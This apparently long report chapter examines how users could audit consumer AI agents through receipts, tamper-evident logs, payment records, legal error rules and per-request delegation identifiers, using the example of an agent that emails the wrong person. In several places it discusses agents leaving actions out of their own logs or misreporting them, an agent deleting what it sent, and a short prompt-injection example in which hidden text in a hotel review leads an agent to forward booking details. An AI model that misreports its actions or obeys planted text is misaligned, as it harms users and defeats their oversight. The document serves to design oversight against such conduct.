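Checking one receipt in a chain can mean processing thousands of others, so long logs need a more efficient structure. Public logs usually arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log operator hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. To show that a receipt belongs to the tree, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level. A tree with 10,000 entries has 14 levels and each hash is 32 bytes, so the proof needs 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, which a phone can check easily. *Right to History* reports the same proof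 size for its own log.

*Right to History* keeps this log on the user's own computer, so the user doesn't have to trust a deployer to store it. But anyone with full administrator access, which on a home computer usually includes the user, can stop the logging program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree. If Maria shows the airline such a log as evidence, the airline can object that she could have edited it. The paper proposes protecting the program with special hardware and having an outside party store the root.

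Zhao gives a short proof that signatures and witnesses can't make up for a missing second source. The proof compares an honest history, in which an agent sends two emails with approval, with a dishonest one, in which the agent also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log, its signatures, and any hash that a witness holds are identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees only the log must reach the same verdict in both. Saying that every email had approval, or that some email lacked it, would be wrong for one of the histories, so the auditor can safely say only that the log doesn't settle the question.

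Zhao cites a similar result from another preprint. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. The sample is small, but the limitation is general because a hash chain can only protect what the software puts into it.

Maria's mail provider already keeps an outside record of her emails in the sent folder. Her app could compare that folder with the agent's receipts. An email without a receipt means the log may be incomplete, and a receipt without an email means the agent may have reported something that never happened. But Maria and her agent use the same mailbox, so an email without a receipt may also be one she sent herself. In Zhao's invented case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account while the signed log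 has three, and nobody can tell whether the agent or a person sent the fourth. The comparison works only if the mail provider also records which program sent each message.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The agent's software can't leave out a receipt if the airline issues it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello on this principle. The airline, the hotel and the mail provider each sign a receipt for what they did at the agent's request. For Maria's flight, it would work like this:

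1. The agent presents an authorization token, a signed digital pass that allows it to act for Maria. The token contains Maria's public encryption key. The agent can't replace this key with its own, because the signature on the token would no longer match.
2. The airline checks the token, changes the flight and writes a receipt.
3. It encrypts the receipt with Maria's public key, so only Maria, who has the matching private key, can read it.
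4. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and sends it to a public log, where independent witnesses confirm the log's current state.
5. Maria's app searches the log for receipts that belong to her token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its deployer has the airline's signing key, so they can't forge a receipt from the airline. Anyone can read the log, but an outsider sees only the encrypted content, an identifier for the service that signed it and a code derived from the token. These can still reveal, for example, that the same unknown person used an airline and a clinic in one afternoon.

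Receipts need little computing time or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds, and a receipt took up 467 bytes. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so the times don't include sending receipts over a network.

Sello's standard fields do not show on their own which of the two Anas the agent emailed. The receipt contains the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output, but not the address, unless the mail provider adds it in an optional field. Maria's app can take the email from the agent's own log, calculate its hash and compare it with the one the mail provider signed. If they match, she knows that the log shows the email as the provider received it, including the address. If the log is missing, she can test a guess only by reproducing the whole input exactly.

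Figuera acknowledges further limits. An agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that issue them (*suppression*), so an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere else. A service can also sign a false receipt to help the deployer (*collusion*). A single receipt can't expose this, but an action that involves several services becomes suspicious if only one of them has a receipt for it. The public log may also fail to return every receipt that matches a search, so Maria would see ten valid receipts and have no sign that another ten exist. If she loses her private key, she can never read her old receipts again.

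The largest obstacle is that services have no reason to issue these receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests that this could change if regulators required receipts, if customers paid more for services that issue them, or if payment companies released money only to merchants that do. Until then, the closest thing Maria can get from her airline is the ordinary confirmation email.

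In other systems the agent's platform signs the receipts. Figuera describes one such specification, Agent Receipts by Otto Jongerius. A platform can issue a receipt for every tool call without waiting for airlines and hotels to cooperate, and it has Maria's instruction, which the airline never sees. But it can also omit or misstate an action, and its signature only shows that it vouches for its own account. This matters less when Maria wants to spot the wrong Ana, because the platform normally gains nothing by hiding the address. It matters more if she claims compensation from the platform.

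Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that only Sello has all four properties on his list. He chose the properties to describe his own design, so the result isn't surprising. In his table, he also marks a system called Signet as lacking signatures by the receiving service, although he writes that Signet's servers have signed their responses with their own keys since version 0.4. Receiver signatures may therefore be less unusual than they appear in the table.

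### What payment protocols record

A purchase receipt has to connect what the buyer asked for with what the merchant sold. Several companies have designed payment protocols for agents, and these protocols record different parts of that connection.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It uses signed records that Google calls *mandates*. If the buyer is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of the shopping cart, and the buyer signs her approval. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an *intent mandate*. It can limit the agent to certain merchants or products, and it has an expiry date.

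In that first version, the intent mandate also contains a description of what the buyer wants, which the shopping agent writes and the buyer confirms. Suppose Maria asks for "a small suitcase I can take on the plane" and the agent writes "suitcase, under 100 euros". If she confirms this without noticing that the size is missing, the signed record will support the merchant when she complains that the suitcase is too big for the cabin. A receipt that also included her original request would show that the agent left out the size.

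OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month. Under the protocol, the buyer confirms the order in ChatGPT, and the merchant receives a payment token that works only for that merchant, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The token records how much the buyer allowed the agent to spend and where, and the merchant's checkout records the items. In the first version, neither the token nor the checkout record contains the conversation that led to the order.

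Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for AI agents in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token that an agent can use once the cardholder has authorised it. The token helps in a dispute about whether the cardholder allowed the agent to pay, but by itself it doesn't show whether the agent bought the right thing.

Companies send most of these records to each other, and the buyer sees only some of them. She sees the cart if she is there to approve it. Afterwards she has the merchant's order confirmation and the charge on her card statement. She can reopen the signed mandate only if the app that stores it lets her. The app should show the mandate and the order side by side for an agent's purchases, because a buyer who was away during the purchase has never seen them together.

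Records designed to protect a company's privacy can be even less useful to a consumer. Farley's format includes a receipt for spending decisions that records the amount, the currency, a broad category and roughly how much of the budget is gone. It deliberately leaves out the agent's identity and has no field for the merchant or the product. A company can use it to prove that a purchase stayed within the budget without revealing the budget. It would not have helped the journalist whose agent bought eggs without asking, because the receipt might have read "31 dollars, groceries, allowed".

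### Mistaken orders under US law

A good receipt can also help a buyer get out of a mistaken order. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A buyer therefore can't get out of an order just because an agent placed it.

Section 10 of the act contains an exception for errors. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system, and that system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She can then avoid the effect of the order if she meets these conditions:

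- When she learns of the error, she promptly notifies the other party and makes clear that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return what she received, or to destroy it if the other party tells her to, and follows the other party's reasonable instructions.
- She has not used what she received or benefited from it.

The seller can't exclude this rule in its terms and conditions. If the rule doesn't apply, the outcome depends on the general law on mistakes and the terms of the contract.

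Suppose Maria lives in one of these states and asks her agent for one suitcase, but it orders ten. She may or may not be able to use the exception. The act refers to an error "made by the individual", and its drafters were thinking of a person who types the wrong number into a website, which Maria did not do. She could argue that the agent is her tool, so its mistake counts as hers, like a typing error. The seller could answer that her error was in choosing the tool, not in her dealings with the shop.

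The shop's checkout page may settle the matter before anyone reaches that question. Many shops show a page with the items and the total and ask the customer to confirm. A person who clicks past this page has had a chance to correct the error, and the shop will say the same when an agent clicks past it, even though Maria never saw the page. The activity log can show whether a review page appeared and what was on it, though that evidence may help the shop more than it helps Maria.

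A receipt most directly affects the condition of prompt notice. Unlike the rules on disputing bank errors, the act doesn't set a number of days, and the buyer's duty to give notice begins when she learns of the mistake. A receipt that reads "Suitcase ordered, 790 dollars" might leave Maria puzzled for a while. If it reads "10 suitcases, 79 dollars each, 790 dollars in total", she can complain within minutes, probably before the shop has packed anything. If she finds out only when ten boxes arrive, she can still give prompt notice, but returning the goods will be harder, and the shop may argue that she had known since the receipt arrived.

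The receipt should therefore give Maria an address for reporting errors, along with the quantity and the cancellation deadline. If she asks the agent to send the notice for her, that message needs its own receipt with the full text, the recipient's address and the time.

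## Who opens bank statements, sent folders and access logs

Even a complete receipt helps Maria only if she opens it. Agents are too new for anyone to know how people treat agent records over several years, but banks, mail services and search engines have kept comparable records for much longer. Most of these records stay in an account or app until the owner decides to look.

### What US law expects of bank customers

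US law relies on people reading their bank statements and can make them bear some of the loss if they don't. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers such as debit card payments, gives a customer 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer, starting when the bank sends the statement that lists it. According to *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rule, a customer who misses the deadline becomes liable only for later transfers that the bank can show would not have happened if she had reported in time.

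Suppose a thief gets the number of Maria's US bank account. She doesn't open her 1 June statement, which lists a $40 transfer she didn't make. The thief takes another $200 on 15 July and $900 on 10 August, and Maria reports all three transfers on 20 August. Her 60 days to report ran out on 31 July, so she may have to bear the $900 loss, but the rule does not make her liable for the $40 or the $200.

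Further limits apply if the thief used a lost or stolen card. Maria loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is missing. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, plus anything the 60-day rule adds. The two days start when she learns of the loss, but the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, says that receiving a statement that shows the unauthorised transfers may be a factor in deciding whether she knew, so an unopened statement can still count against her. The bank must allow more time in extenuating circumstances. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* gives hospital stays and extended travel as examples.

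Cheques come under section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact with variations. West Virginia's version, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, requires customers to examine their statements with "reasonable promptness". A customer who doesn't can lose her claim for a forged cheque if the bank proves that the delay cost it money. She can also lose her claim for later cheques by the same forger, once she has had a reasonable time, at most 30 days, to examine the first statement. If the bank was careless too, it shares the loss with her. After one year, she has no claim even if the bank was careless.

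These periods run whether or not the customer opens the statement, because the bank only has to make it available. The law firm Chapman (2017) reports that a woman lost certain claims over withdrawals by her estranged husband. The withdrawals appeared on statements that she could have read online well before the 30-day review period in her account agreement ended.

However, the customer has to report only what she "should reasonably have discovered" from the record. A statement can list only a cheque's number, amount and date, so if a thief changes the payee's name but not the amount, the entry looks normal. The customer can find the change only on the cheque itself. Somebody must keep the cheque, or be able to supply a legible copy, for seven years.

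An agent's summary with a receipt behind each line follows the same pattern. But the line "Email sent, 14:05" doesn't show Maria who received the email, just as a cheque number doesn't show the payee. If her deployer showed her only that line, it would have a weak case for blaming her for missing the mistake.

### Charges that people stop noticing

Subscriptions provide some evidence on whether people act on what their statements show. A subscription renews automatically, so the charge can appear on a customer's statement every month. When her card expires or goes missing, she usually has to decide whether she still wants the subscription and, if so, give the service her new card details.

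Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used card replacements to find out how many people were paying for something they no longer wanted. They used transaction data from a large US payment card network to follow 635,021 subscriptions to ten services, which their agreement with the network prevents them from naming. About 2 in 100 of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8 in 100 per month in the two months around a card replacement. Customers' spending on groceries and fuel returned fully to its earlier level, which suggests that they kept using the account as before and had not simply moved their subscriptions to another card.

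To estimate what this is worth to the sellers, Einav and colleagues built a simple model of a subscriber. Her net benefit from the service in month t, after subtracting the price, is

v(t) = ρ · v(t−1) + ε(t)

Here ρ is the extent to which last month's benefit carries over, and ε is a random change. With probability λ, the subscriber thinks about the subscription in a given month and cancels if v is below zero. Otherwise the charge goes through, whatever v is. λ is 1 in the month after a card replacement because she has to make a decision.

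The estimates of λ averaged 0.18 and ranged from about 0.05 to 0.50 across the ten services. Under this model, sellers' revenue was on average 87% higher than it would have been if subscribers had always paid attention, with increases ranging from 14% to more than 200% depending on the service.

A λ of 0.18 also means that 67% of subscribers (0.82 × 0.82) would go two months without thinking about the charge, about as long as Regulation E gives them to report an unauthorised transfer. The comparison is rough because a charge from an unknown company is more conspicuous than one from a familiar streaming service, and because the model describes how people decide to cancel, not whether they read their statements.

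The data also fit a different explanation. Some subscribers may see the charge every month but put off the nuisance of cancelling, and some may drop a service they still like because they can't be bothered to enter a new card number. A second model, in which everyone pays attention but switching takes effort, puts the average increase in revenue at 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but they call the evidence for this circumstantial. Under either explanation, a line on a monthly statement prompted far fewer cancellations than having to choose whether to keep the service.

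If Maria has told her agent to renew an airport lounge pass every month, a list of past payments may not make her reconsider that standing instruction. Einav and colleagues estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would cut the extra revenue from inattention by 45%. An agent's permission to spend could similarly expire unless the user renews it periodically.

People also look less when they have reason to expect bad news. *The Ostrich in Us* (2025) uses bank data that include logins to compare each customer's attention with their own past behaviour, which rules out the explanation that poorer customers log in less often. Customers paid more attention when they had more cash and when income arrived. Their attention dropped when their balance became negative, and dropped further as the overdraft grew.

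Maria might also put off opening her agent's record at the end of an expensive month, when an error would hurt most. But she has a better reason to look than a customer with an overdraft, who usually knows roughly what she will find and can't easily change it. An agent's mistake may come as a surprise and be reversible. A text alert from the bank would reach Maria even if she didn't log in.

### Sent mail

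A sent folder contains the message itself, with its text, attachments, time and recipient. For Maria's email it is better than any summary because it shows the university address the agent used, though some mail apps display only a name until the reader taps it. The presence of a message in the folder is stronger evidence than its absence, since an agent with full access to the mailbox may be able to delete what it sent.

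People probably search their sent folder when they have a question and seldom read through it. Research on how people return to old emails supports the claim about searching. In *How Do People Re-find Files, Emails and Web Pages?*, Jones, Wenning and Bruce had people find items again after two to four weeks. People preferred to go through their folders for files, but their most common first choice for emails was to search.

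People's behavior after finding a message also suggests that they came with a purpose. *Large-scale analysis of email search and organizational strategies* examined the logs of a popular web mail service and found that people were more likely to access information and respond to messages during a search session. In logs from 100,000 users of Outlook's web version, people went back to messages for similar reasons. They wanted something from the text or an attachment, or they still had to reply to the message or delete it.

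There is much less evidence that people seldom read the folder through, which is the second half of the hypothesis. These studies cover the whole mailbox and mostly concern *re-finding*, which *What Makes Re-finding Information Difficult?* describes as locating information that people "have previously seen or accessed". Reading through a folder to check for problems is a different activity. In *Understanding re-finding behavior in naturalistic email interaction logs*, Elsweiler, Harvey and Hacker observed 47 people's email use over time and identified re-finding in the logs with reasonable accuracy. The same approach could probably show how often people browse their sent mail without looking for a particular message.

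Maria can't re-find the email to Ana under this definition, because she has never seen it. If she had written it herself, she might remember a phrase to search for, but the agent chose the wording. Searching is hard even when people know the mail. *Exploring Query Patterns in Email Search* describes searches with many queries in which users clicked on the same messages or folders several times, apparently because they were lost.

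Maria can find the mistake by searching her sent folder for "Ana" and checking the address, but she needs a reason to search, such as the right Ana asking on Monday why Maria isn't in Lisbon. Even then, the folder may not show whether she or the agent sent the email. The next day, she would probably remember that she hadn't written it. Three months later, she might assume that she had picked the wrong contact herself and keep letting the agent choose recipients.

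### Search histories and voice recordings

Google's My Activity page lets account holders view and delete the searches, videos, map use and other activity Google has stored about them. An agent could offer a similar history page, with a line for each action showing the time and the device.

Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, asked 153 people in the US to look at their own Google My Activity pages. All had used their Google accounts for more than three years, and the page had existed for four or five years, but only 36% had opened it before. During the study they explored it for two minutes and scrolled past about 100 activities on average, or just over a second each. A third were surprised, mostly by how much Google had stored.

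The researchers then used a browser extension to show participants up to nine of their own activities and asked whether they remembered them. The results depended on the age of the entry and on the service. (A few participants had no entry for some of the combinations, which lowers the figures slightly.)

| Type of activity | Remembered after 2 to 12 days | Remembered after about 18 months |
|---|---|---|
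| Google Search | 92% | 53% |
| Google Maps | 65% | 42% |

Farke and colleagues suspect that people remembered Maps entries less well than searches because Maps creates some entries without the user doing anything, while users type their searches themselves. If this explanation is right, people would probably remember an agent's entries poorly too, since all of them describe things the user didn't do herself. Maria would remember hers no better than the Maps users remembered theirs after a week.

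After viewing the page, 40% of participants were less concerned about Google's data collection, 45% were as concerned as before and 15% were more concerned. Only 25% planned to use Google's products differently. A follow-up paper, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2024), calls the fall in concern "contrary to expectations". The 2021 study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may explain part of the change. It also didn't test whether anyone could spot an incorrect entry. But it suggests that a long and orderly history can reassure people who have hardly read it. About 20% of the participants suspected that the page didn't show everything Google collects, which they couldn't check by reading it.

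Voice recording histories contain more errors for people to catch. Smart speakers should record only when someone addresses them, but they sometimes mistake other sounds for their name. In a survey published in 2019, 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers listened to recordings from their own devices and said more than 10% were unintentional. The median owner had 1,850 stored interactions, which at that rate would include more than 185 unintentional recordings.

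Of these owners, 56% did not know that they could review their recordings. Awareness was similar in a YouGov poll, where about 41% of smart speaker owners knew they could access them. Of the 51 people in the 2019 survey who did know, 34 had reviewed their recordings on individual occasions and three did so regularly. Those 37 were 32% of all the owners surveyed, close to the 36% for My Activity. Many said they had looked out of curiosity, and others wanted to know what the speaker had heard after it gave an inappropriate answer.

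In *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*, Sharma and Mondal studied 80 users of Google's voice assistant and found that the My Activity page, though useful, did not help long-time users manage their data effectively. Participants were uncomfortable sharing 17.7% of the stored items with Google. Showing them even one sensitive item made the page significantly more usable, so the researchers built a program to identify such items, which achieved an F1 score of 95%.

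An agent's history could use the same idea and put the entry most likely to need attention at the top. That would be harder to automate than detecting sensitive recordings. A program can recognise a medical question from its words, but it would have to flag Maria's email from indirect signs, such as a second contact with the same first name.

### Audit trails

Companies and public authorities keep audit trails mostly for auditors, investigators and privacy officers, who read them as part of their job. A hospital, for example, logs which employee opened which patient's record, and a bank logs who changed a customer's address. These readers know the codes in the log and can ask colleagues for an explanation. They rarely try to read the whole log, and instead take a sample or start from a complaint and follow one case.

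Sampling suits an auditor because it measures how common a problem is. If 5% of a company's 10,000 emails went to the wrong person, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, and almost any ten would show the auditor that the company has a problem.

For Maria it matters a great deal. Her agent's log has 42 entries, and two of them contain errors. If she reads five at random, her chance of seeing at least one of the two is

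1 − (37/42 × 36/41) ≈ 0.23

The subtracted term is the probability that both errors are among the 37 entries she doesn't read. If the software shows her only the five consequential actions and she reads two at random, her chance of finding at least one error rises to 70%. She would do better still to read all five, because a random sample could miss the action involving the wrong Ana.

A complaint is a more useful starting point for Maria, but she has to be the one who complains. A hospital has many patients who might notice something, and one complaint can lead an investigator to a whole series of improper look-ups. The only other people who might raise the alarm about Maria's agent are those it affects, such as Jonas or either Ana, and they can't see her log.

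Some authorities let people see the access logs for their own data. A data tracker on Estonia's state portal shows residents which authorities have looked up their data in participating registers. Some health services let patients see who has opened their medical records. The people who read these logs are untrained and unpaid, but they know things about their own lives that an auditor doesn't.

Suppose a nurse opens her former husband's medical record. An auditor may see ordinary work by an employee with the right permissions, but the former husband recognises her name at once and knows she has no reason to look. He may also be alarmed by the unfamiliar name of a laboratory technician who processed his blood test, because he can't easily tell which strangers have a good reason to open his record.

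Maria has the same strengths and weaknesses. Only she can tell from the log that she meant the other Ana, but she would have trouble deciding whether a failed save at 14:06 was a problem. Her record should explain any step that would look odd to someone who doesn't know the software. She also needs a way to ask about an entry that makes her suspicious. US banks have to provide something similar. When a bank reports the result of its investigation into a disputed transfer, it must tell the customer that she can request the documents it used (Consumer Compliance Outlook, 2021).

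### From a statement line to an agent's action

The case for expecting similar behaviour with agents rests on several premises, and some carry over better than others.

Most people don't open a record without a reason. Only about a third of users had ever looked at their search histories or voice recordings, and a handful did so regularly. These figures probably won't apply exactly to agents. My Activity mostly lists things users did themselves, so they have little to check, whereas an agent may have just spent their money. Maria may read everything in the first week, but a safeguard that depends on her reading the log every evening will probably stop working after a few months without visible trouble.

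When people do look at these records, they usually have a specific question, and this should apply to agent logs too. Maria will want to know whether the agent told Ana or what the flight cost, so the record should let her search by person, amount or date. Search helps less with errors that cause no visible trouble. The wrong Ana may write back to ask what the email is about, but nothing will prompt Maria to check for the missing dietary note until Jonas is sitting in a restaurant.

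A reader also has to recognise a wrong entry. A bank customer compares each line with her memory of what she bought, and the figures from My Activity show how such memories fade. When an agent acts for Maria, she remembers only the instruction she gave, not the action itself. She should see the record on the same day, because a year later she will have forgotten both the request and the reason for it.

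The analogy is weakest in the format of the entries. Each line on a card statement has a date, a merchant and an amount, so a reader can scan thirty lines and stop at the largest amount or an unfamiliar shop. Most of the actions Maria's agent took have no amount.

| Consequential action | What her card statement shows | What she would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight changed | Airline, 3 November, 60 euros | Date, route and fee |
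| Hotel dates changed | Nothing, if the price stays the same | Whether the nights match the new flights |
| Calendar event moved | Nothing | Date, time and guests |
| Email to Ana | Nothing | The full address and the text |
| Itinerary edited | Nothing | Added and deleted lines |

The only action on her statement was done correctly. Both errors are in actions that cost nothing, so sorting the agent's record by price would put them at the bottom. No other single value can replace the amount, because different kinds of action go wrong in different ways. The software could rank actions by how hard they are to undo or how many people they affect, but someone would have to choose that ranking, and a bad choice could hide an error as effectively as a long log does.

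A bank customer can use her balance to check whether her statement is complete. If she starts the month with 1,200 euros and the statement lists payments of 60 and 340, she should have 800 left. If she has only 700, the list is missing 100 euros, and she can notice this without knowing what the payment was for. Maria can't check for missing entries this way because her agent's emails and edits have no amounts to add up.

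Finally, the law sets out whom a bank customer must notify of an error and by when, and it limits what she can lose. These rules may not cover a mistaken payment by an agent, since Maria gave it the card herself and the bank may regard the payment as authorised. They don't apply to emails or edited documents. A 60-day review period makes sense when somebody can still refund the money at the end of it, but it doesn't help when an email has gone to the wrong person.

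## Activity histories in current agents and a timeline across accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic keep their agents' work in the chat where the user asked for it, rather than listing each action on its own line, as a bank statement does with payments. A user who wants to know what the agent did last Tuesday has to find the right chat and scroll through it.

### What ChatGPT keeps

OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent, but it described that product's records in more detail than those of its successor. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent took screenshots of its remote browser to operate it. The chat, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the user's conversation history until she deleted them, and OpenAI then removed them from its systems within 90 days. A user who doubted the agent's summary could therefore check it against the screenshots. The agent took no screenshots while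 the user controlled the browser herself, for example to type a password.

OpenAI introduced the successor, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Business release notes*. It works through connected apps or a browser that runs in the cloud, and it can continue after the user closes their laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow the agent's progress in the conversation. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation there before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or takes other actions that would be hard to reverse. The page describes no separate list of actions, no export and no way to undo an action, and it does not specify whether screenshots stay in the chat as they did before.

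Conversations are kept in several places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that Work chats in the cloud appear on all of a user's devices, while local chats run on her computer. Codex, the coding agent, has a separate history. If Maria used her phone to move her trip and later asked the desktop app to update a travel expenses file on her laptop, she might not find both chats on her phone.

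ChatGPT can also act on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new message in Gmail. OpenAI's *Tasks in ChatGPT* describes a list called "Scheduled", where users review, edit, pause or delete these tasks. The list shows Maria which standing instructions she has given, but she needs a record of past actions to find out what a task has already changed in her accounts.

Deleting a record and stopping an agent are separate steps. When a user disconnects an app, ChatGPT loses access to it but keeps the old conversations that used its data. Only deleting a conversation removes both the conversation and the data in it, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. Neither step reverses an action. If Maria deletes the Lisbon chat, the wrong Ana still has the email, and Maria has lost her copy of the instruction. Users of other products also have trouble with this distinction.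 In *What Actually Happens When You Delete Your Copilot History via Privacy Settings*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, Petr_Calgary (2026) said he could not find a clear statement of what deleting the history does to scheduled tasks, so he tested it himself.

OpenAI offers its business customers much more. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes exportable log files that nobody can change once written, with events for each run, trigger and connected app. At least 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes. So OpenAI already has the technology for a structured activity log, although its business logs for the retired ChatGPT agent included conversations but not individual actions.

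### What Claude keeps

According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Cowork, its agent for longer tasks, began running sessions remotely in July 2026 and saving them, with their files, to the user's account. In September, Anthropic began making Cowork's functions available in every Claude conversation. Conversations stay in the user's history until she deletes them, and Anthropic then normally removes them from its systems within 30 days, as its *Can you delete data sent via Claude?* explains. Users can also export their data, but it's unclear whether the export lists each of the agent's actions separately.

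Anthropic has one feature that summarizes a user's activity across many conversations, a dashboard described in *Reflect with Claude*. It covers the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months and shows the user's main topics, the types of task she works on and when she uses Claude most. Maria could learn from it that she spends a lot of time planning trips, but it is not designed to show which emails Claude sent.

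On 21 October 2026, Anthropic released Claude Duet, an experimental agent that monitors users' connected accounts and contacts them when something needs attention. Some US subscribers can get it through a waiting list. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) reports that users talk to Duet in one main thread and can open separate channels for different topics. Duet sends a brief every morning and progress updates during the day, and it puts finished files in a "Make" tab. An email or a changed hotel booking isn't a file, so Maria would presumably have to look for those in the thread.

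Users of the preview can't watch Duet work in its browser or take the browser over, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent manages work across thousands of connected apps*. They have to rely on what Duet shows them before and after it acts. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic designed Duet to get the user's approval for messages, payments, signatures and deletions, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* adds that it shows exactly what it plans to send or pay. For other actions, a classifier, a program that judges whether an action is acceptable, can approve them in the user's place.

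With Duet, Maria would see the email to Ana in advance, but probably not the change to her calendar. The itinerary is harder to classify, because the agent deletes a line while editing the document. If Duet treats this as an edit, a later record is Maria's only chance to notice the missing line.

### The products compared

The table is current as of November 2026. "Not stated" means the product's help pages don't answer the question, and "unclear" means Anthropic's public information isn't enough to answer it.

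| | ChatGPT agent (retired) | ChatGPT Work | Claude with Cowork | Claude Duet (preview) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one entry? | A chat with browsing history and screenshots | A chat with progress, confirmations and the result | A conversation with its files | A message in a thread or channel, or a finished file |
| Who writes it? | The model writes the messages, the software takes the screenshots | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear |
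| How long does it last? | Until the user deletes it, then up to 90 days | Depends on the user's data settings | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days | Unclear |
| Can the user export it? | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, but the level of detail is unclear | Unclear |
| Can the user undo an action from it? | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Unclear |
| Does it cover other companies' apps? | Yes, what the agent did there in that chat | Yes, what the agent did there in that chat | Yes, what the agent did there in that conversation | Yes, through connected apps and a browser |

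The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Its entries don't apply to other products that act for their users, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's agents on Windows and Amazon's Alexa+.

"Yes" in the last row means a chat can include what this agent did in Gmail or on an airline's website, but not what another company's agent did there or what the airline changed afterwards. If the airline cancels Maria's new flight on 10 November, the chat from 3 November will still show the flight as booked.

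A timeline needs a better unit than the chat. A chat works well as a record of one request if it contains only that request and all of it, as Maria's Lisbon chat does. But a Duet thread that runs for months contains hundreds of requests, and a scheduled task can act on an instruction from last spring.

### Why software can't sort a log by request afterwards

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, show why it doesn't work to simply collect every tool call and let software determine later which calls belong together. Both work at Splunk, which sells log analysis software. They use *delegation* to mean a lasting permission that a person gives an agent, which can cover many separate runs.

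Suppose Maria makes a second request two minutes after the first: "Let my old university friends know when I'll be in Lisbon." At 14:05 the agent emails the new dates to Ana Duarte's university address. The email went to the right person if the agent sent it for the second request, but it is the mistake described earlier if the agent sent it for the first. The log entry has the same time, recipient and text in both cases.

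In the paper's notation, E is the set of logged events, D is the set of delegations, and R, a subset of D × E, is the relation that assigns events to delegations. An ordinary log contains E, some facts about each event, and perhaps which event caused which. If it doesn't record which delegation each event belongs to, the same log fits more than one R. With two requests and five consequential actions, each belonging to one request, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments. Maria can rule out most of them, since a request to tell her friends about Lisbon wouldn't involve changing the hotel. But software that guesses the missing assignments is most likely to fail on ambiguous cases such as the email to Ana.

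Mishra and Sharad use an example to show that two assignments of calls to delegations can fit the same log, but the example doesn't demonstrate this. They sort six calls to workplace apps once by trace and once by app. The first trace contains exactly the three Google Drive calls, so both methods give the same assignment. The proof doesn't depend on the example, because moving any one call from one delegation to the other leaves the log unchanged.

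Many systems already give each session, such as a chat, a number. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why that isn't enough. An agent may pass the hotel booking to a subagent, whose work then appears under a different session number. The agent may also fail, restart and get a new number for the same request. And a plain number can't show that the subagent's authority originally came from Maria.

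### An identifier for each request

Their solution is to record the delegation at the moment of each action. A *gateway*, a program through which all of the agent's tool calls pass, attaches a *delegation identifier* to every call. For Maria it could work like this:

1. She sends her message at 13:58, and the software creates the identifier L1 and stores it with her exact words.
2. The agent hands the hotel booking to a subagent. The software creates L2 for that part of the work and records L1 as its parent.
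3. The gateway adds L1 or L2 to each tool call before the call leaves for the airline, the hotel or the mail provider.
4. When Maria opens the request, her app collects every action under L1 and under any identifier that descends from it.

The software has to assign the identifiers, because a model that could choose them might file an action under the wrong request. Mishra and Sharad also want rules on who may create an identifier and how it connects to a logged-in user. Without such rules, two companies could use the same field for different things.

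They translate each app's operations into four basic verbs: read, write, share and invoke. Optional labels record details such as whether information went to someone outside the organisation. Maria could then ask for everything her agent shared with other people during the Lisbon request, in any app. The verbs alone wouldn't give her enough detail, since "share" doesn't show which Ana received what. The scheme deliberately doesn't store message contents, so a consumer timeline would have to take the full address from the receipt.

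An identifier shows which request an action was taken under, but not whether Maria wanted the action. Suppose a hotel review contains hidden text telling AI agents to forward booking details to a stranger, and Maria's agent obeys. The forwarded email would carry the identifier L1, so it would appear among the actions for her Lisbon request. Maria could spot an email she never asked for more easily there than in a list of all the emails in her account that day.

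Some actions don't follow from a new request. For a task that runs whenever a certain kind of email arrives, the standing instruction can be the parent and each run can have its own identifier. The timeline should show the email that triggered the run, so Maria can see why her agent was active while she was asleep. When an agent such as Duet drafts a reply on its own initiative, the entry should state that the agent suggested it and when Maria approved it, because listing it as her request would be inaccurate.

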